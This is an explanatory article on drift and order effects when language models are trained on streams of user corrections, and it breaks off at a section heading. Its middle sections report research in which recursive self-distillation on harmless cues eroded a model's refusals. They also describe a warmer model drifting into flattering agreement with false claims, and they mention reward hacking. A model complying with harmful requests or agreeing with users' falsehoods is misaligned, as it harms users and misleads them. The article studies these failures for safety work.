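# Drift and order effects when models learn from streams of user corrections

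## How user corrections change a model

Some language models keep changing after release because their developers train them on what users say, click, edit or rate. A *correction* is any signal from a user that a response should have been different. An *update* is one change made in response to corrections, either to the model's weights (the billions of numbers that turn a prompt into a response), to a small add-on set of weights, or to notes that the model reads. *Adaptation* is the change that users asked for through their corrections. Updates can also cause changes that nobody asked for, and *drift* is the accumulation of these changes, measured against a fixed earlier version of the model. The same corrections can also produce a different model if they arrive in a different order.

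*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO answer. The model replies "YES, water is wet." The user complains that the answer should be only YES or NO.

If the conversation continues, the model can take account of the complaint in its next reply without any training. The complaint doesn't carry over to a new conversation unless a developer turns it into an update, which can be done in several ways. The complaint can count as a thumbs-down for the sentence. Someone can add "YES" to a file of example answers, or pair the two answers and mark the bare YES as better. A program can store a note that this user means format instructions literally. Kleine Buening and colleagues use self-distillation. They work out how the model would have answered if it had seen the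 complaint first, then train it to answer that way without seeing the complaint.

A user who complains that a reply is too long may want the model to follow format instructions exactly, or may just prefer short answers. If training teaches the model the second preference, it will also shorten replies to people who wanted a full explanation, which is how drift can start.

### What each kind of correction reveals

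A thumbs or star rating records whether a user liked a response, but not why. A thumbs-down for "YES, water is wet" could come from a user who dislikes the extra words or from one who thinks water isn't wet. Few users rate anything, and those who do have more often had a bad experience than a good one. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a deployed system whose raw feedback put its quality at 34%, compared with 83% after adjusting for which users responded. Timing also distorts ratings. According to *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chat models in production, users often give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the clarifying question that led to it, so a model trained to predict thumbs learns to score long answers above questions.

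When a model writes directly into a user's work, the developer can see what the user does with the text. The code editor Cursor records whether programmers accept suggestions from its autocomplete model, Tab, which handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain). This signal comes from ordinary use, so it doesn't depend on users choosing to rate the suggestions. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) notes that such implicit signals proved more useful than star ratings in machine translation. But a programmer may keep a faulty edit because nobody has hit the bug yet, or undo a good one because the plan changed.

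Follow-up messages can tell the developer what was wrong with a response. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sort negative feedback into four types. The user may rephrase the request, say that the response was wrong, say how to fix it, or ask for something missing. The content of the feedback helps models revise their responses. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, asked models to revise responses from real conversations. According to a judge model, a large model resolved the problem in 89% of cases with the user's feedback and 70% without it, while a small model did so in 53% with feedback and 26% without.

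Much of this feedback is personal, though. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model decide whether each piece should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it classified only 47.9% that way. For example, one user asked for a pasta recipe and later added that it should be vegan, but others who ask for a pasta recipe may not want a vegan one. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that a single message can also ask for several changes that hold under different conditions. Praise is rarer than complaints and no safer to learn from, because users tend to praise a model for not refusing an improper request, as Liu and colleagues found when they read through examples.

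Example files are the most deliberate kind of correction. A customer of a *fine-tuning service* uploads prompts with the responses it wants, and the provider trains a model further on them to produce a customised version. OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. The examples show what the customer wants in the cases they cover, but usually not in others, such as harmful requests. OpenAI therefore tests the resulting model in 13 safety categories and blocks models that fail too often. It is now winding the service down; according to OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, eligible existing customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027. Microsoft runs a similar service, and both companies let customers fine-tune a model that has already been fine-tuned, so a customer can apply several rounds of corrections in sequence.

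### Where the change is stored

A change to shared weights affects everyone who uses the model. Cursor updates the shared weights of its coding agent, Composer, and can release a new version as often as every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. If many programmers in one language dislike comments in their code, the model may also leave comments out for programmers in other languages.

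An *adapter* can confine the change. The usual type is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. The developer freezes the main weights and adds to a weight matrix $W$ the product of two narrow matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Training changes only $A$ and $B$. The rank $r$ is the width of their narrow side, and $\alpha$ scales what they add to the original weights. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has nearly 17 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter for it has about 131,000. That is small enough to store a separate adapter for each user or organisation. *Small Is Enough* (2026) uses one per user to rewrite AI-edited text in that person's own style. Removing the adapter restores the original model. *Learning through Discernment* notes that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning but also forgets less. Using LoRA does not by itself keep users' corrections separate. The baseline in *LoRA-generating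 hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) is a single adapter trained across all users, which spreads corrections between them just as shared weights do.

Some adapters last for a single session. The one in *Parametric Session States Recover Retrieval Intent without Replaying History* (2026) condenses a conversation to help the system search for relevant material, and the system removes the adapter before the model writes its answer. A misleading correction stored in the adapter can spoil one user's session.

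Corrections saved as written notes don't change the model's weights. A program saves a note such as "YES or NO means one word" and adds it to later prompts where it seems relevant, so it affects one person, or everyone whose assistant reads the same notes. *RADE* (2026), a proposed design for deployed assistants, keeps user preferences and recent facts outside the model in this way. Notes are also easier to undo. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that an operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from weights.

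### How training turns a correction into new weights

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its weights determine the probability of each possible next token. Training starts from a *loss*, a number that is high when those probabilities are far from what the trainer wants. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. A *gradient step* moves all the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

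$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\eta$ is the *learning rate*, which scales the step. A single step might make the bare YES slightly more probable, but it also changes weights that help produce other answers, so a correction about water can alter a reply about tax. The gradient depends on the current weights, so the same correction produces a different step after a hundred others than before them. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that performance was more sensitive to the learning rate than to any other setting. If the rate is too high, training makes good responses less probable along with the bad.

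Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the supplied answer more probable, token by token:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability, $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the next token of the wanted answer and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. For the water question, someone has to supply "YES" as the answer. SFT treats every example as right, so raw conversation logs make poor training data. Kleine Buening and colleagues used SFT to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on logged responses from a collection in which users showed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. Some of the responses also came from older, weaker models. The model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 81.9 to 73.2.

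Preference training uses the rejected answer too. In direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, each example is a prompt with a preferred response $y_w$ (the bare YES) and a dispreferred one $y_l$ (the sentence):

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The ratio $\rho(y)$ is the current model's probability of giving response $y$, divided by the *reference model*'s probability, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The reference model is normally a frozen copy from before this round of training, and $\beta$ sets how closely the new model has to stay to it. The loss falls as $\rho$ for the preferred response rises relative to $\rho$ for the dispreferred one. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong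 order cause the largest updates. Because the loss depends only on how the two ratios compare, it can fall even while both responses become less probable. The lost probability then goes to responses that nobody compared.

Most users never see two answers side by side. KTO, named after the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, works from single good or bad ratings. With its default weights, the loss for a thumbs-down is

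$$L_{\text{KTO}} = 1 - \sigma\left(\beta\left(z_0 - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)\right)$$

and for a thumbs-up the two terms in the inner bracket change places. The baseline $z_0$ estimates how far the model has moved from the reference model overall. A response whose probability has already moved very far up or down hardly affects the weights any more. That protects the model from some mistaken ratings, at the price of ignoring some that are correct but hard to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO in models from 1 to 30 billion parameters.

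*Reinforcement learning* needs only a score for what the model did. The model (the "policy") tries different responses, each gets a reward, and training makes the high-reward responses more probable. Jackson and colleagues illustrate this with Tab, where an accepted suggestion gets a reward of 0.75, a rejected one gets $-0.25$, and showing no suggestion gets 0. If a programmer accepts with probability $p$, the average reward for showing the suggestion is $0.75p - 0.25(1-p)$, which is positive exactly when $p$ exceeds 25%. The model therefore learns when to show a suggestion as well as what to suggest. For chat, developers usually train a second network, the reward model, to predict which responses people prefer, and use its scores as the rewards.

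### The penalty for moving away

A policy that chases reward alone may wander into responses on which the reward model is unreliable. The standard remedy, as Rafailov and colleagues set it out, is to maximise reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average, over the new model's own responses, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response has become. Suppose the reference model gives the bare YES with probability 0.3 and the sentence with probability 0.7, and training changes these to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then $0.9\ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.7)$, or about 0.79. It is zero when the two models are identical. The developer chooses $\beta$, the penalty per unit of divergence, and DPO includes the same penalty through its own $\beta$.

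The reference model and the strength of the penalty for departing from it, $\beta$, determine how much users can change a model. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that when users disagree, the ideal DPO solution can still favour the minority's answer if the reference model favoured it strongly enough. With a 60–40 split, this requires the reference model to have made the minority's answer about 58 times as probable as the majority's when $\beta$ is 0.1, but only 1.5 times as probable when $\beta$ is 1. A strong penalty therefore protects old behaviour from majority corrections as well as from noise. The penalty applies only to prompts in the training data, so it doesn't directly limit changes on other prompts. If a developer makes the latest version the new reference model after every round, the penalty limits how far the model moves in each round but not how far it drifts overall.

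### On-policy data and the timing of updates

Data are *on-policy* when the current version of the model produced the responses. The basic method of reinforcement learning assumes this, because it estimates which of the model's own behaviors lead to higher reward. After each update, the existing responses come from a previous version, so the developer has to release the new version to collect more on-policy data. Each round of release and collection took 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab when Jackson and colleagues described it. SFT, DPO and KTO can run on stored responses, including another model's. This is cheaper, but the corrections may then concern mistakes that the current model no longer makes.

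In *batch retraining*, the developer collects corrections for weeks or months, then trains, tests and releases a new version. The weights stay fixed between releases. In *continual updating*, the model learns while it serves users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an imaginary coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct a suggestion, so that after six months nobody is using the model that the evaluators tested. Composer falls somewhere between the two, because each five-hour cycle trains on a large batch and runs a set of tests before release. Developers can shuffle a batch, which obscures the order in which the corrections arrived, but a model that updates after every message has to learn from them in that order.

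### Refusals and the two safety rates

Developers use the same methods to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and later corrections change the same weights that store this behavior. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) uses a typical mixture of supervised examples: 350 harmful prompts paired with refusals, and 150 prompts that look harmful but aren't, paired with helpful answers. Without the second group, a model can learn to refuse any prompt that contains an alarming word.

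Two rates measure the result. The *harmful compliance rate*, which papers usually call attack success rate, is the share of harmful test requests that the model carries out. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado gave each model 240 such requests and used a separate judge model to label the responses. The *over-refusal rate* is the share of harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses, which they measured with harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. Neither rate is enough alone, since a model that refuses everything has a harmful compliance rate of zero. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed their supervised safety examples into the later training of Mistral-7B, a small open model, harmful compliance ended on average 51.1 percentage points below the original model's, and over-refusal on the harder set of harmless prompts ended 53.4 points above it.

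## Drift: what it is and how it builds up

Drift is the build-up of changes that nobody asked for. To find it, developers have to compare the current model with a fixed earlier version, such as the first release. Comparing each version only with the one just before it can hide drift. If the share of harmful requests that a model carries out rises by half a percentage point in each of forty updates, no single update looks alarming, but the total rise is 20 points.

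Adaptation can look the same as drift on a chart, but users asked for the change. Someone who complains about long answers and then gets shorter ones has got what they wanted, even if the model has changed a lot.

A user's preferences can change while the model stays the same, which work on personalization often calls "preference drift". For example, a person who liked short answers may start studying for an exam, want full explanations, and begin complaining about the short answers. This is a reason for the model to adapt, but it doesn't mean the model was faulty.

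Two versions of a model can also score differently by chance. A model that refuses each harmful request with probability one half will usually refuse between 40 and 60 out of 100, so a five-point gap between two versions may be due to chance alone. Updates also vary by chance, because each one depends on which users happened to write in. This variation has no consistent direction, so most of it cancels out over many updates.

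Catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an earlier behaviour through training on something else, overlaps with drift. One large update can cause it. Unwanted losses that build up over many updates count as drift too. Drift also includes habits the model picks up, such as flattery. Some forgetting is welcome, since a user who has changed their mind wants the model to drop the old habit.

### When a warmer model stops disagreeing

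Suppose a user keeps telling an assistant to be warmer. After some weeks of updates, its replies are kinder, and it has also stopped pointing out the user's mistakes. The kinder tone is adaptation, but the second change is harder to classify because the user may never have mentioned it.

One test is to prompt the original model with "be warm with me" and give it a false claim. If it corrects the claim kindly, warmth didn't require agreement, and the trained model's failure to disagree is drift. If the original model also agrees with the claim, part of the fault lies in how it interprets "warm", and training has made that fault permanent. The change is still drift, since the user asked only about tone.

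People tend to approve of replies that agree with them, and a thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user liked a reply's kindness or its agreement. Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026) warn in *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* that a personalized model can treat past approval as a signal to agree with the user's beliefs, and then reinforce those beliefs, including false ones, over repeated conversations. They recommend separating a user's taste in replies from the truth of the user's claims, which would mean not treating a thumbs-up for a kind reply as a request to drop objections.

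If a user says "stop contradicting me", the resulting change is adaptation rather than drift, though it may be a bad one. The definition depends on whether someone asked for the change, not on whether the change is good. The same change is drift for other users when the updates go into shared weights, because they get a warmer and more agreeable model without having asked for either.

### How self-distillation adapts a model

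The self-distillation method of Kleine Buening and colleagues shows adaptation working with nothing but ordinary messages. It repeats these steps:

1. The model receives the conversation so far and writes a response. The program records the probability that the model gave to each token.
2. The user replies with a message, such as a complaint that the answer should have been only YES or NO.
3. The program inserts this message into the original prompt, with a note that it comes from later in the conversation and should guide the answer. With this longer prompt, the same model computes how probable each token of its old response would have been. It doesn't write a new response.
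4. For token number $i$, the program divides the new probability, $q_i$, by the old one, $p_i$, and takes the logarithm:

$$A_i = \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

5. A gradient step makes tokens with a positive $A_i$ more probable and tokens with a negative $A_i$ less probable. The next conversation starts from the updated model.

Suppose a model answers "YES, water is wet." It gave "YES" a probability of 0.80 at first and 0.90 with the complaint in its prompt, so the log-ratio is $\ln(0.90/0.80)$, or about 0.12. The probability of the comma fell from 0.60 to 0.03, a log-ratio of about −3.0. Training then has little effect on "YES" but strongly discourages the comma, where the unwanted sentence began.

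Researchers call the model with the extra message in its prompt the *teacher* and the model without it the *student*. On average, the update in step 5 reduces the KL divergence between student and teacher. The program holds the teacher's probabilities fixed during each step, so the student moves towards the teacher. But the two share one set of weights, and the method uses no frozen copy of the original model, so every update also changes the teacher.

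The log-ratios can identify relevant complaints quite precisely. When a simulated user asked for a more formal version of an email, the strongest negative values fell on words like "Hey" and "Quick". When the user instead moved on to a multiplication problem, the values stayed close to zero, so the model learned almost nothing from the email. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge, though, that the method can't distinguish an honest request from an attempt to push the model towards unsafe behaviour.

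For their first personalization test, they trained Qwen3-4B to summarise posts for a user who liked concise, casual, beginner-friendly writing. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, played the user and judged the summaries. After 50 interactions, which is only about three updates at a batch size of 16, the judge preferred the trained model to the original in over 85% of comparisons. After 200 interactions, it did so in over 95%. The trained model matched, and sometimes beat, the original model even when the original had a full description of the user's taste in its prompt.

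In another run, the experimenters reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, for example from concise and casual to detailed and professional. The model soon dropped the old style and took up the new one. By the definition above, this is adaptation to a change in the user.

In a longer run, the experimenters trained Qwen3-8B on three user preferences in turn, with 500 interactions for each: no emojis, no filler praise such as "Good question", and short answers with little formatting. Claude Haiku 4.5 played the user and judge here because smaller models proved too unreliable. For each preference, the experimenters compared the current model with the version from just before they introduced that preference. The model retained the earlier preferences while it learned the later ones.

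These results show that a few dozen messages can change a model's style, and that one change need not erase another. They don't show whether the same would happen with real users. The simulated users were told to hold a particular taste and respond accordingly, while real users are less consistent and often write about something else. The three preferences also didn't conflict, since all of them favour plainer text, and learning one may even help the model learn the next.

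A win rate on the requested style also doesn't measure other behaviour. In a separate experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models on about 14,000 real conversations and checked for side effects. Qwen3-8B improved on all the main benchmarks. Qwen3-4B followed instructions slightly better, but its score on a set of hard prompts, mostly maths and coding, fell from 9.0 to 7.8. None of these benchmarks measured whether the models still refused harmful requests.

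### How the same method can wear away refusals

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) tested refusals directly in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*. They took 20 harmful requests that two open models, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B, refused or answered safely. They then repeatedly trained each model on its own responses to those requests, without writing any harmful answers for it to copy.

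The extra context for the teacher was a short, harmless cue, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". As a control, the researchers tried "Do not help with my request". They then measured harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, none of which appeared in training.

They ran the method in two forms. In the on-policy form, as in the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, the student writes the response without the cue and the teacher rescores it. In the off-policy form, the model writes its response with the cue in the prompt, then learns to give the same response without the cue. With "Excellent" as the cue, the off-policy form raised harmful compliance from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 14B and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 14B. The on-policy form raised it less, but Qwen3 14B still reached 73% with "I like Owls". The control cue left compliance roughly unchanged or lowered it.

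The test from the warmth example clearly shows that the cues themselves didn't ask for compliance. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues put the cues in the original models' prompts without any training, the models refused as often as before, or more often.

They next replaced the fixed cue with a simulated user, which is closer to how a real product works. One persona was an enthusiastic learner and the other valued practical usefulness. Both had instructions to accept refusals and not to pressure the model, and at the start they praised it for refusing. Compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 55% in the on-policy form and 64% in the off-policy form. But in the off-policy form, the user stated a preference for clear, accessible explanations before seeing any answer, so only the 55% result comes from users reacting to what the model wrote.

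The simulated users in the on-policy runs were also instructed to praise whatever the model wrote, so once it began to answer harmful requests, they praised those answers too. The praise can't have started the change, since all the first answers were safe, but it may have reinforced it. A real user with good intentions would presumably object at some point.

#### Why approval of refusals can lead to compliance

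Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of the first few words. Training copies that change into the weights. The next teacher starts from the changed model and adds the cue's effect again, so the changes accumulate. They found that the trained model moved steadily away from the original and that most of the difference was in the opening tokens. Those tokens matter a great deal for safety, because a model that doesn't open with a refusal often goes on to answer.

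The best evidence for this account comes from removing the repetition. Abdel Sadek and colleagues froze the teacher at the original model and ran the off-policy method again with the cue "Excellent". Compliance didn't rise. Ordinary supervised training on the same 20 safe answers slightly lowered it. So the rise in compliance required a teacher that changed along with the student, since neither the cue nor the safe answers caused it alone. The experiment doesn't establish the rest of the account, including why the changes lead towards compliance rather than, say, longer refusals.

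The 97% figure is not a reliable forecast for deployed models. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested many checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training), discarded those that produced too much gibberish, and reported the one that scored worst for safety on a separate set of validation questions. A developer who stopped training earlier might have seen a much lower figure. The training was also unusually narrow. Each update used one request, and reaching the 97% checkpoint took six passes through the same 20 requests, or 120 updates. The on-policy run with "Excellent" took 50 passes, or 1,000 updates.

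In early trials, random harmless prompts alone didn't cause the problem. The researchers had to search for harmless prompts that did, by estimating which ones would push the model towards the answers of an already misaligned model. Training on those prompts raised Qwen3 14B's compliance to 53% with on-policy training and 83% with off-policy training. Mixing in random harmless prompts didn't reliably protect the model. When they made up 15 of the 20 training prompts, Qwen3 14B's compliance still reached 72% with off-policy training, but fell to 14% with on-policy training.

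That last number is most relevant to the personalization tests of Kleine Buening and colleagues, who used the on-policy form, varied prompts and a single pass through the data. Their models may well have kept their refusals, but a win rate does not show whether they did. The usual capability tests would not have revealed the misalignment in the earlier experiment either, because the misaligned models did as well as before at school mathematics and at following instructions.

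### How small biases outgrow noise

Simple arithmetic shows why drift can escape notice. Suppose a single number measures some behaviour, such as how readily the model agrees with users, and each update changes it by a constant bias $b$ plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. After $n$ updates, the biases add up to $bn$. The random changes partly cancel because they go in both directions. Their variances add up to $n\sigma^2$, so the typical size of the total noise is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$.

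The two are equal when

$$bn = \sigma\sqrt{n}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n = \left(\frac{\sigma}{b}\right)^2$$

With noise of 1 and a bias of 0.1 per update, this happens after 100 updates:

| Updates | Total bias | Typical total noise |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 400 | 40 | 20 |

If each update adds a bias one tenth the size of its noise, a developer who tests one update will probably conclude that nothing happened. After 400 updates, the accumulated bias is twice the accumulated noise. Noise alone can also move a model away from its starting point, but it takes four times as many updates to move it twice as far.

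Collecting more corrections per update doesn't solve this. Using 100 times as many independent corrections cuts the noise in the average to a tenth, but if users on the whole reward agreement, the average still favours agreement. In the example, noise and bias would then be equal from the first update. That does make the bias easier to detect for a developer who tests for it.

The bias can grow as the model moves if the model's earlier changes influence its next lesson, as in the experiment with a moving teacher. For example, if the bias in each update is 0.1 plus 2% of the distance already covered, the total drift after 100 updates is about 31, compared with 10 if the bias stays at 0.1.

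Now suppose each update also pulls the model 5% of the way back to its starting point. The total bias then levels off at $0.1/0.05 = 2$, and the noise at about 3.2. A penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model creates this kind of pull. If the reference moves along with the model, the penalty instead pulls the model towards its most recent position.

### Fixed and moving reference models

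It is possible to work out how much protection a moving reference gives up. Treat the penalty as a hard limit, so that no round of training may move the model more than 0.02 nats from the reference. A *nat* is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural ones. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, turns this into a limit on *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models can give to any set of responses:

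$$\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{2}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.02}{2}} = 0.1$$

With a distance limit of 0.1 per round, a model that refuses some request 90% of the time before a round must still refuse it at least 80% of the time afterwards. If the developer makes the new model the reference after each round, the allowances add up to 1.0 after ten rounds. That is the largest possible distance, so the ten limits together don't rule out any change from the original model.

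The exact figures for a single behaviour are nearly as bad. Suppose the original model carries out a certain harmful request 8% of the time. One round under the 0.02 limit can raise this to about 14%, two rounds to 21%, and ten rounds to 92%. If the limit is always measured from the original model, compliance can't go above about 14%, however many rounds there are.

A model can also move too far from a fixed reference if the penalty is weak. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes runs in which the reward climbs steadily while the KL divergence from the frozen reference grows without limit. Scores on separate test questions fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. It recommends keeping the original reference and either strengthening the penalty or stopping sooner. Refreshing the reference would reduce the measured divergence without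 bringing the model closer to the original.

There is still a serious case for moving the reference. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a fixed penalty limits how much a model can learn. They reset the reference during training and got better summaries. They argue that a reward model tends to be wrong at narrow peaks, where a small change in the response changes the score sharply, and that resets steer training towards flatter regions, where the scores are more reliable. They got even better results by penalising sharpness directly and dropping the KL penalty.

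A fixed reference also works poorly when it gives the right answer a very low probability. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) argues this for image-describing models trained on increasingly difficult comparisons. Raising the probability of a correct description from one in a million under the reference to one half gives a KL divergence of about 6.2 nats on that prompt, some 300 times the limit in the example above. The paper proposes using the model from the previous stage as the new reference.

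These arguments concern how well a model learns a task. They don't show that its behaviour outside the task stays the same, which is the concern for a model that learns from its users. A developer can partly achieve both by training against a recent version of the model and separately limiting its distance from the original. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) does this for image generators. Its training target moves with the model, and a separate penalty keeps the model close to its pretrained version. The penalty's strength varies with the reward because a strong penalty slows learning. For language models, Hoy and Celik's *STABLE* (2025) sets a budget for each adapter update, such as a maximum KL divergence from the base model, and shrinks updates that exceed it.

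Even a fixed reference protects some behaviours better than others. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the usual form of the penalty is large when the new model often gives responses that the reference rarely gave. The penalty is much smaller when the new model stops doing something that was already rare. If the original model would challenge a particular false claim in only 2% of its replies, the assistant that grew warmer could stop challenging it entirely and add only about 0.02 nats to the penalty. If no training prompt raises the claim, the penalty doesn't measure the change at all.

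### Lasting preferences and passing context

Limiting how much a model changes in total doesn't determine which changes are worth making. A user who asks for a short answer may prefer short answers in general, or may just be in a hurry. If the model is updated on every such message, it will accumulate lessons that applied only briefly.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *SPRInG*, try to pick out the messages worth learning from. They keep a separate adapter for each user and give every new piece of the user's writing a score:

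$$S = -\log\frac{p_{\text{adapter}}}{p_{\text{base}}} + \alpha\log p_{\text{base}}$$

Here $p_{\text{base}}$ is the probability that the original model gives the text, and $p_{\text{adapter}}$ is the probability with the user's adapter in place. Both are averages over tokens, so length doesn't matter. If the adapter already predicts the text much better than the base model does, it has learned the habit and the score is low. The term with $\alpha$ lowers the score of text that is improbable even under the base model, such as gibberish. The program trains the adapter on the 30% of texts with the highest scores. It also keeps up to 50 texts that the adapter still predicts badly, and looks up relevant ones when it writes.

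They tested this on abstracts by 100 real researchers and product reviews by 100 real customers. They divided each person's texts into five periods by date. Texts from the first and last periods differed 1.9 to 7.1 times as much as random samples from the same person, depending on the measure. This is firm evidence that people's writing changes, though a researcher who moves to a new topic hasn't necessarily changed their taste.

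Choosing which texts to train on helped with abstracts. Kim and Kim measured ROUGE-1, the word overlap between the model's text and what the person actually wrote. With the adapter alone, the score was 0.324 after training on the top 30% of texts, 0.312 after training on a random 30%, and 0.300 after training on everything. For reviews, the choice made almost no difference: the top 30% scored 0.313 and the random sample 0.312. On most measures, looking up old texts improved the results more than choosing the training texts did.

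The score probably doesn't work for the reason it was designed to. When Kim and Kim varied $\alpha$ from zero to infinity, ROUGE-1 for abstracts stayed at 0.323 or 0.324. With an infinite $\alpha$, the score ranks texts only by their probability under the base model and ignores whether the adapter has already learned the habit. If the method worked by detecting new, lasting preferences, this should have lowered ROUGE-1, but it didn't. The results support training on fewer and more ordinary texts, but they don't show that the program can distinguish a lasting change from a passing one.

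Kim and Kim also replaced the writing in two of a person's five periods with somebody else's, then switched back. ROUGE-1 was never more than 0.007 lower than in the run without the switch, so the adapter handled sudden change well. But the test included no change that the model should have ignored. Kim and Kim acknowledge that a passing topic can still look like a new preference, which they call "false drift".

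Hwang and colleagues have the model write down its guesses before it learns from them. Their program splits the conversation history into chunks, and for each chunk the model lists possible preferences, with a confidence from 1 to 5. The model then reviews several of these lists together, merges guesses that agree and revises those that later evidence contradicts. During self-distillation, the teacher's and student's prompts both include the resulting list, and the teacher's also includes the user's next message.

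In an online test with simulated users, plain self-distillation started well but got worse as the history grew. When the history no longer fit in the prompt, the program kept only the recent part and dropped older evidence. Adding the lists of guesses made performance steadier. With the lists, the average win rate against the original model over 50 to 250 interactions rose from 84.5% to 88.9% for Qwen3.5-4B and from 89.0% to 90.3% for Qwen3.5-9B, but fell from 87.0% to 86.3% for Gemma4-4B.

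How the program revises the guesses matters too. Hwang and colleagues tried a simpler version that kept one running summary and rewrote it after each chunk. Each rewrite started from the last one and inherited its mistakes, as happens with a moving reference, and recent remarks displaced older preferences that still held. On a task where Gemma4-4B had to predict which flight a user would choose, the running summary reduced accuracy from 61.8% to 50.5%, while reviewing several lists together gave 62.3%.

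These gains are modest, and the study doesn't test whether the guesses stay within their proper scope. But a written guess such as "prefers a warm tone" has a practical advantage over a change in the weights, because a person can read it and notice when it turns into "prefers agreement".

### Training one adapter again and again

An adapter that belongs to one user can also drift, and on a phone or laptop nobody but the user may be monitoring it. In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) studied three models small enough for such devices, each with about a billion parameters or fewer. They trained one LoRA adapter per model on three tasks in a row, without replaying earlier examples. The tasks were judging whether a central bank's statement favours higher or lower interest rates, answering school science questions,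 and solving arithmetic problems.

These are standard benchmarks and not the wishes of actual users, so the study says more about repeated training than about personalization. Its value is that Paula and colleagues compared every version with the original model on a fixed set of prompts that they never used for training. The table gives the average KL divergence from the original, in nats, for the next token:

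| Model | After bank statements | After science | After arithmetic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.02 | 3.68 | 8.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 0.47 | 0.37 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.49 | 0.66 | 3.80 |

Each stage had only 500 examples, or about 31 updates. In the first stage, the same procedure moved Gemma six times as far as the other models. A developer therefore can't assume that the number of updates that is safe for one model is safe for another.

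Gemma also forgot the most. Its accuracy on bank statements fell from 55% right after it learned the task to about 31% after the science questions. Training on arithmetic made the models worse at arithmetic. Gemma's accuracy fell from 37% before any training to 14% at the end, and Llama's fell from 51% to 24%. Qwen's had risen to 49% before the arithmetic training, then dropped to 38%. A plausible reason is that the examples contained only final answers, so the models learned to skip the working.

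A model can move far from the original and still improve. Qwen ended with a KL divergence of more than 3 nats from the original, while its average accuracy over the three tasks rose from 38% to 59%. Much of that distance was adaptation. KL divergence measures only the size of the change, so evaluators must separately check whether the change is desirable.

Paula and colleagues found that versions further from the original tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.68 over 18 versions. But that figure combines runs with the tasks in the original order and runs with the order reversed. The correlation was −0.85 in the original order and −0.29 in the reversed order, the latter too weak to distinguish from chance with so few versions. The order also affected the final models. After training on the same three sets of examples, Gemma averaged 32% when arithmetic came last and 41% when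 it came first.

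## Why the order of corrections matters

A gap like Gemma's can arise even when users and developers make no mistakes, because each gradient step starts from the weights left by the earlier steps.

### Two corrections in two orders

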